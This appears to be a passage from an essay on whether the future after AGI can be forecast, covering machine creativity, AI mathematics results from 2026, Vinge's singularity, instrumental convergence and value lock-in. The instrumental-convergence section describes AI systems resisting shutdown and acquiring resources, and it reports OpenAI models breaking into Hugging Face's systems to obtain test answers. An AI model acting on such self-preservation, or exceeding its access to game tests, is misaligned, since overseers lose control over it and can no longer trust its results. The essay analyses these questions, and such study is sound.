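Forecasters can also predict quantities without knowing the new concepts that progress will depend on. The cost of solar power kept falling through changes in cell design that they did not have to foresee. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would become good enough at proving theorems during the next century to transform pure mathematics completely. His forecast is coming true early, although it was about the growth of knowledge, which Popper's second step seems to say cannot be predicted. Gowers could make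 it because he did not have to know any of the proofs.

A device built on known principles is the easiest to predict, because people can work out that it is possible before they can build it, as Tsiolkovsky did with rockets.

An invention can be surprising even if it requires no new concepts. The inventors of RSA encryption described it in 1977 using mathematics that was about two centuries old, so predicting it earlier was logically possible. The difficulty is that there are too many combinations of known ideas to consider. Ten thousand known components form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, nearly all of them worthless. Many of the technologies that past forecasters missed were probably new combinations of known ideas. The number of combinations may be a bigger obstacle to predicting AGI's successor than the lack of concepts.

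### Could a machine form new concepts?

Whether AGI's successor will be conceptually novel depends partly on whether AI systems can form new concepts. If they can only recombine human concepts, their inventions will at least be describable in human terms. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. Their co-author Lerchner argues that a computer only manipulates symbols, which a being with experience must first connect to the physical world. On this view, today's models achieve superhuman results by using speed and memory to apply concepts that people formed.

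Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person could have done that either. Physicists needed more than two centuries and many experiments that nobody in 1650 could have performed. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, from Kepler's orbits and Galileo's falling bodies to Newton's law of gravitation.

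A 2022 experiment also provides some direct evidence against a strict barrier. Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues showed a program videos of moving objects, without telling it any physics, and had it work out how many variables it needed to predict the motion. Physicists use four variables for a double pendulum, two angles and two speeds, and the program estimated 4.7. When the researchers made it use four, two roughly matched the angles, and the researchers could not interpret the other two. This is far short of inventing the concept of force, but the program found its variables in raw images rather than in human writing.

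Even a machine that could form new concepts would have to check them against the world. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. A model might propose a thousand new laws of chemistry in an hour, but the reactions that test them would take as long as ever. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if the bottleneck is real, recursive improvement might proceed at the pace of experimental science. Large groups of AGI systems could still become far more capable than a single system, since they would not need new concepts to divide up work.

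The philosopher Margaret Boden's classification of creativity, which the study adopts, makes the question more precise. Boden calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new only to the person who has it or new to all of humanity. She distinguishes three kinds:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules. AlphaGo's famous 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised expert commentators, but it was a legal move in Go.
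- Transformative creativity changes the rules or creates new ones, as quantum theory and Cubism did.

In principle, a forecaster could have described the first two kinds of creativity in advance. Conceptual novelty corresponds to the third kind, transformative creativity. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI's achievements so far, including its new theorems, belong mostly to the first two kinds, and that transformative creativity may be the hallmark of superintelligence.

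In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI system given only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He said that the AI systems of 2025 clearly could not.

This is a better test than the pre-Newtonian example because one person is known to have passed it. Einstein worked from a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, the fact that all bodies fall equally fast, and a theory of curved space that Bernhard Riemann had developed in 1854. But the test would be hard to run fairly. The training text must exclude later physics, and much less text survives from before 1915 than modern models use, so a failure might only reflect a shortage of data. A success could also be misleading, because an examiner who asks whether gravity might be a matter of geometry has given away the main idea, much as MacIntyre's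 forecaster did with the wheel.

### The mathematical results of 2026

AI's results in mathematics are the best recent evidence on machine creativity. The batch that OpenAI published in October included results on 90 of the top 500 open problems, according to a ranking quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working with the company's model Claude, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports. Computers are good at searching for counterexamples, which may need no new ideas, but that skill cannot explain this proof.

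The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October, is a strong candidate for real novelty. A unique game is a puzzle in which each clue links two variables, so that the value of either determines the value of the other. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the clues can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. Proofs of this type encode a possible solution so redundantly that a checker can catch mistakes by reading only a few symbols. The Hadamard Code turns a 10-bit message into 1,024 bits, while the Long Code turns it into 2^1024 bits, a number with 309 digits.

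Attempts to prove the conjecture with these two codes had stalled. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, explained in a three-hour lecture how the AI got around the codes' limitations with a new code based on trees (Aaronson 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*). In October, she said that the proof introduces a completely new construction (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*).

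A strict definition of conceptual novelty would exclude even this, because codes and trees are old ideas and a specialist from 2025 could follow the lecture. But that definition is too strict to be useful. It would also exclude almost all of mathematics, including calculus, because mathematicians define every new concept in terms of older ones. Rescher's emphasis on questions suggests a better test, whether an idea lets people ask things they could not have asked before.

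Solving a stated problem can't pass this test by itself, because the question already existed. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for instance, would answer a question from 1999. But the method used to solve a problem can pass. Around 1830 Évariste Galois solved the old problem of which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written with a formula using roots. His answer used what mathematicians now call groups, and later generations used groups to ask new questions about crystals and subatomic particles. Nobody could have predicted groups or their later uses just from knowing that Galois had solved the problem.

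The early signs for AI's methods are mixed. In May an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's conjecture that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane can grow only slightly faster than n. According to *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026), the model used powerful existing results from algebraic number theory, which makes the refutation a good example of combinational creativity. Its construction raised the exponent of n above 1 by only about 10^-38, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon increased the gain to 0.014. The Decoder reports that within a week other people had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. The technique was therefore useful beyond its original problem, though the second conjecture was also an existing question.

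Quanta Magazine reports that an AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. One mathematician expects others to generalise it into "a little bit of a zoo". If they do, that will raise some new questions. But people may have missed the object partly because they trusted the paper, in which case finding it depended more on doubting the paper than on having a new concept.

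Many mathematicians are less hopeful. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned in an open letter that treating open problems as tests for AI could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Defector explains that new conjectures usually grow out of the struggle to settle old ones, so a machine that skips the struggle may use up good questions faster than anyone replaces them. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves.

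OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 stated problems and got solutions to at least 372 of them. thezvi notes that most runs used a single prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. Nobody asked for new questions, so the fact that the output was mostly answers is evidence of how companies have used AI, but only weak evidence of what AI can do.

Kauffman's argument is also weakest in mathematics. A simple program could print every possible proof in a formal system, starting with the shortest, and check each one. The program would be useless in practice, because with 100 symbols there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters. Still, it means that every proof the AI found was on a list that someone could have specified in advance. No such list exists for the uses of a screwdriver or the concepts of a future physics. AI's results in physics have been weaker. According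 to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, trying to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity and did not get one.

The 2026 results therefore show extraordinary exploratory and combinational creativity but leave the abstraction barrier largely untested. Mathematicians may need years to find out whether any of the new methods contains an idea like Galois's. OpenAI has published its agents' reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems, and many of the papers are more than 100 pages long.

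## Do minds smarter than ours make the future harder to predict?

A new concept is hard to foresee no matter who comes up with it. If the inventor is a machine much smarter than the forecaster, the forecaster also has to guess what it would do. Some writers conclude that everything after superintelligence is unknowable. Others reply that intelligence makes some outcomes easier to predict, and a few argue that advanced AI could make the distant future more predictable than ever.

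### Vinge's wall

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is the best-known statement of the pessimistic view. Vinge expected technology to produce minds greater than human ones, probably between 2005 and 2030, and called this a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" much nearer the present.

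The future would be harder to predict partly because progress would be faster. Suppose a forecaster can see 20 years of ordinary progress ahead. If progress becomes 100 times faster, those 20 years fit into about ten weeks, so the same forecaster, with the same skill, can no longer help anyone plan for next year.

Vinge thought the quality of the new minds would matter more than their speed. He called a human-level mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman" and doubted that this was the right model for them. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight, and people might be in the dog's position relative to the new minds. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea on an email list, where Hal Finney called this kind of analogy attractive and asked whether people could understand posthumans at all.

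The analogy is imperfect because dogs, unlike people, have no theories. People can prove things about machines far more capable than themselves. For example, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and this limit applies to a superintelligence too. Even Vinge thought some general features of a world with superhuman minds were predictable. In 1993, he predicted that strongly superhuman minds would exchange information much faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

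### Predicting a better chess player

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised a simple argument that such a barrier exists. You can't predict every move of a chess player who is better than you, because if you could, you could play those moves yourself and be just as good.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
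2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who makes the same decisions is equally smart.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Yampolskiy claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its ultimate goals. The proof needs two assumptions besides the definition. Step 2 assumes that the prediction arrives in time to use and that the person predicting could carry out the action. Step 3 assumes that intelligence consists only of the decisions a system produces. Someone who predicted a chess program's moves by running a second copy of it would meet step 2's assumption, but most people would say that the copy was doing the thinking.

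Even if both assumptions are granted, the proof rules out only predicting every decision correctly. It does not rule out getting 95 per cent of them right. A club player can often guess a grandmaster's next move, particularly an obvious recapture, and still lose every game because they miss the few moves that matter. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence, but the proof does not establish this.

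Less intelligent minds can be unpredictable too. A chess grandmaster can't predict a beginner's blunders. Yampolskiy quotes the observation that an AI less competent than people could still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to handle. He also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for determining whether every program will show a given behaviour. The theorem applies even to very stupid programs. Like Turing's theorem, it is compatible with many individual programs being easy to predict.

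### Knowing the result without the moves

Yudkowsky's own conclusion from the chess example was more hopeful than Vinge's. A spectator who can't predict the better player's moves can still predict that the better player will win. Chess ratings put numbers on this. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating lead | Expected score |
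|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

As the gap in skill between two players widens, the result becomes more certain, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to guess. Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. As a rough illustration, a spectator who thinks four moves are equally likely each time gains 2 bits of information from each move the program makes, or 80 bits over 40 moves. Learning that a 99 per cent favourite has won provides about 0.01 bits.

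The same separation appears in physics. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules. For some of these, the only known way to find out what every cell will do is to run the whole process. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the large-scale behaviour of some such systems was still predictable.

Applied to AGI's successor, this reply implies that a superintelligence will tend to get what it aims for, which is useful only to someone who knows the aim. Chess has an agreed definition of winning, but nobody can yet look inside an advanced AI system and read off a complete list of its goals. The reply also fails if two superintelligences with opposing aims are evenly matched, because a spectator could only give each a 50 per cent chance, as with two chess players of the same rating. And an aim usually leaves most of the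 world unspecified. Someone who knew that a superintelligence would cure a disease still wouldn't know whether the cure would be a pill, or what else would change along the way.

In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom suggested a way to predict a superintelligence's aims. People will create the first superintelligence, so it may be enough to work out which values the most influential people will hold at that time. Each plausible set of values would define a state towards which the world would move, and there might be fairly few of them. This assumes that the creators can pass on their values accurately, and that "freedom" or "welfare" would mean much the same to a civilisation with unimaginable powers as to the people who wrote the word down.

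### What weaker minds could already do

Epoch AI answers the chess objection with its lower bound, which is that a billion smarter AI systems could build anything a billion expert-level ones could. Similarly, a chess beginner who sees a forced checkmate in two moves can infer that a grandmaster in that position can win as well, perhaps by a route the beginner would never find.

Economists already use this reasoning when they ask what would happen to output if AI only matched human abilities, and some of them arrive at growth of over 30 per cent a year. The reasoning works well for Vinge's weakly superhuman minds, which have human abilities at higher speed, and it gives a lower bound for stronger minds.

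This lower bound on what smarter systems could do has no matching upper bound. Even if a billion expert-level systems could not develop nanotechnology within a few years, a smarter system still might, and Epoch AI claims only that such a negative result would show people what they disagree about. The lower bound can also fail if smarter systems need much more computing power. If each needs a thousand times as much, the same chips would run a million of them instead of a billion, and the million might be worse at work that mostly consists of running many tests in parallel.

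The lower bound describes what machines could do, so we can't use it to predict what they will do. People could have returned to the Moon at any time in the half-century after 1972, but chose to spend their money on other things. A superintelligence, or the people directing it, might likewise have no interest in a technology on today's lists.

### Means that suit many goals

Another reply is that some behaviour may be predictable without knowing the goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, such as improving and protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to plant forests would both benefit from more energy and computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

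People can also recognise such means in unfamiliar machines. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital, a website on AI theory, in which explorers find a giant alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but if it contains superconducting cables, they can guess that it moves electricity efficiently, because that helps with almost any purpose.

A simple example shows why many goals lead to the same first step. Suppose a machine faces two doors. The left door leads to one outcome and the right door to a choice of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the machine's goal, there is a 75 per cent chance that it will go right. With 99 outcomes behind the right door, the chance is 99 per cent. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this type, in which keeping options open is the better choice for most possible goals.

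The percentages depend on treating all goals as equally likely, but nobody will choose an AI system's goals at random. Developers might choose goals that require few resources, or they might reward a system for leaving things alone. The argument also depends on what actions a system can take. The best chess programs have been superhuman for decades and have never tried to acquire resources, because they can only choose between legal moves. The argument applies better to agents that can act freely on the internet. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems to get test answers behaved roughly as Omohundro would have predicted, although training that rewarded high scores however they were achieved could explain this without a general drive for resources.

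Yampolskiy goes further and claims that all such drives reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. This seems too strong, because an agent with a small task and a deadline would often do better to start work than to spend the time becoming more intelligent.

Where the argument applies, it predicts that advanced AI will use a great deal of energy and computing power, and will resist interference unless its designers prevent this. It doesn't predict what the AI will use the energy for. Someone in 1800 could have correctly predicted that people would want ever more energy without foreseeing that some of it would run video games.

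### Could advanced AI make the future more stable?

All these replies are attempts to predict the future beyond a barrier that Vinge thought was there. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-in" that AGI could instead remove much of the uncertainty. They call a feature of society locked in if its future is truly uncertain before some moment and far fewer outcomes are possible afterwards. The feature can keep changing within a narrow range.

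Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, describes how this might work. Suppose one government, or a close alliance, dominates the world and wants a constitution to last. It could take these steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. Put it in charge of law enforcement and the military, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution.
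3. Store copies of the AGI in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the working versions have not drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Countries could also enforce treaties this way if each could verify what the others' machines were built to do.

Past rulers couldn't do this because they died, and their successors wanted different things. Digital minds need not age. A government that designed most new minds could also choose their preferences, so that nobody wanted to rebel. A ruler wouldn't need all these powers at the start. A government secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

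Copying is the best-understood part of the mechanism. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, relies on notes by Riedel about digital error correction, in which a system keeps several copies of anything important and uses them to undo changes. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each year, and the majority then repairs the rest:

| Number of copies | Average time until most are corrupted in the same year |
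|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years |
| 3 | About 330,000 years |
| 5 | About 100 million years |
| 7 | About 29 billion years |

By this calculation, seven copies would outlast the Sun, but it assumes that the copies fail independently, and real copies share a design. If an attack or a hidden flaw had a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting all of them together, their average survival time could not exceed a million years, however many copies there were.

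The other conditions are harder to meet. The AGI must have the goal its makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Those in power must want permanence, and outsiders must be unable to overthrow them, either because no rivals remain or because defence has become much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks distant star systems might be easy to defend, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

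In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would do much to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it degrades over time. He therefore thinks value lock-in would require one power to take over the world suddenly, as in the most extreme versions of an intelligence explosion, and he considers this unlikely. Even a power that managed it might meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

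A defender could answer that nations change because their people do, and that software rots because nobody keeps checking it against the original. But an AGI from 2040 that could confirm its successors still understood the constitution as it did might have no view on a case involving something nobody had thought of in 2040. Every conceptually new invention would reopen the question of what the rules required. Lock-in is therefore much easier at technological maturity, when few surprises are left, and MacAskill lists the end of major inventions among the things that would make it possible. This does little to help a forecaster predict what those inventions will be.

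Competition might keep the world changing, and Karnofsky thinks it is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He adds that competition can have predictable results too. If societies fight over resources forever, the hardest-working and most aggressive beings may end up filling the galaxy. He contrasts this with full lock-in and with a world that stays open, perhaps because people deliberately protect its diversity. He also suggests that lock-in becomes more likely over time, since an open society can close at any moment and a closed one may never reopen. If a society had a steady 1 per cent chance of closing each century, the chance that it would close within 10,000 years would be 63 per cent. If the chance instead halved every century as the society learned to protect itself, the total would never exceed about 2 per cent. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in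 any of this.

MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future will be to fall by only about a third this century. That could mean a one-in-three chance that everything important is settled, or a near certainty that some of it is. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly and then comes to rest. Someone watching the wheel can be sure that the ball will stop without knowing where, so expecting lock-in is of little use to a forecaster today. The future would become predictable only to people living after lock-in, and the years just before it might be the hardest to foresee.

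### Do AI forecasters see further?

MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast over longer periods than people can, which would help any ruler avoid mistakes. AI forecasters have improved. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the seasonal forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

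Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that such contests involve a lot of luck, because each has only about fifty questions. The people who enter are also not necessarily the world's best. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, between a team of the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The professionals still took the top four individual places this summer, and they beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points, so the near-tie depends on selecting the best bots.

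The bots' advantage is mostly in research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. In half an hour it can do analysis that would take the person working with it a week, and it can base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before.

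Those strengths matter less over decades. All 297 questions in the spring round of the professional comparison, run by Metaculus, concerned events between January and May. Over a few months, most of the conditions a forecast relies on stay the same. Suppose they have a 2 per cent chance of changing in any four-month period. A forecaster who ignored this possibility would be wrong to do so on about one question in a contest of fifty and could easily win, so the contest can't show whether a forecaster understands what might change those conditions. Over 30 years, or 90 such periods, the conditions would have only a 16 per cent chance of staying the same.

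AI forecasters also have less to work from on long-range questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises them for anchoring on market prices and changing their forecasts when the market moves. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, but the criticism is relevant here because there is no market price for molecular assemblers in 2060. There are also no past cases of AGI being replaced from which to estimate a base rate. Developers can let a bot practise on old questions repeatedly by wiping its memory each time, but questions that took 30 years to settle are scarce and often vague.

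Skill can somewhat extend how far ahead people can predict. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged those 60 days away. That is five times as far ahead, but still less than a year. In some systems, even large improvements in accuracy extend predictions only slightly. If small errors double every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only ten weeks. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days for a similar reason, and nobody knows how much of history is as sensitive to small errors.

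Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, although competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. AI may become much better than people at such forecasts. But a machine forecasting what comes after AGI would have to predict inventors more capable than itself, so the chess argument applies to it too. The inventors would also improve as the forecaster did. AI might help more with exploratory engineering, by checking thousands of proposed designs against known physics, since a design that physics allows stays possible however clever later machines become.

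Researchers could test long-range forecasting skill without waiting decades by training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it about 2020. Like Hassabis's proposed test on general relativity, this would require keeping later knowledge out of both the training text and the questions. The model could make thousands of forecasts in an afternoon, but they would all concern the same 30 years, so a model that missed the spread of the internet could get hundreds of them wrong for that reason alone.
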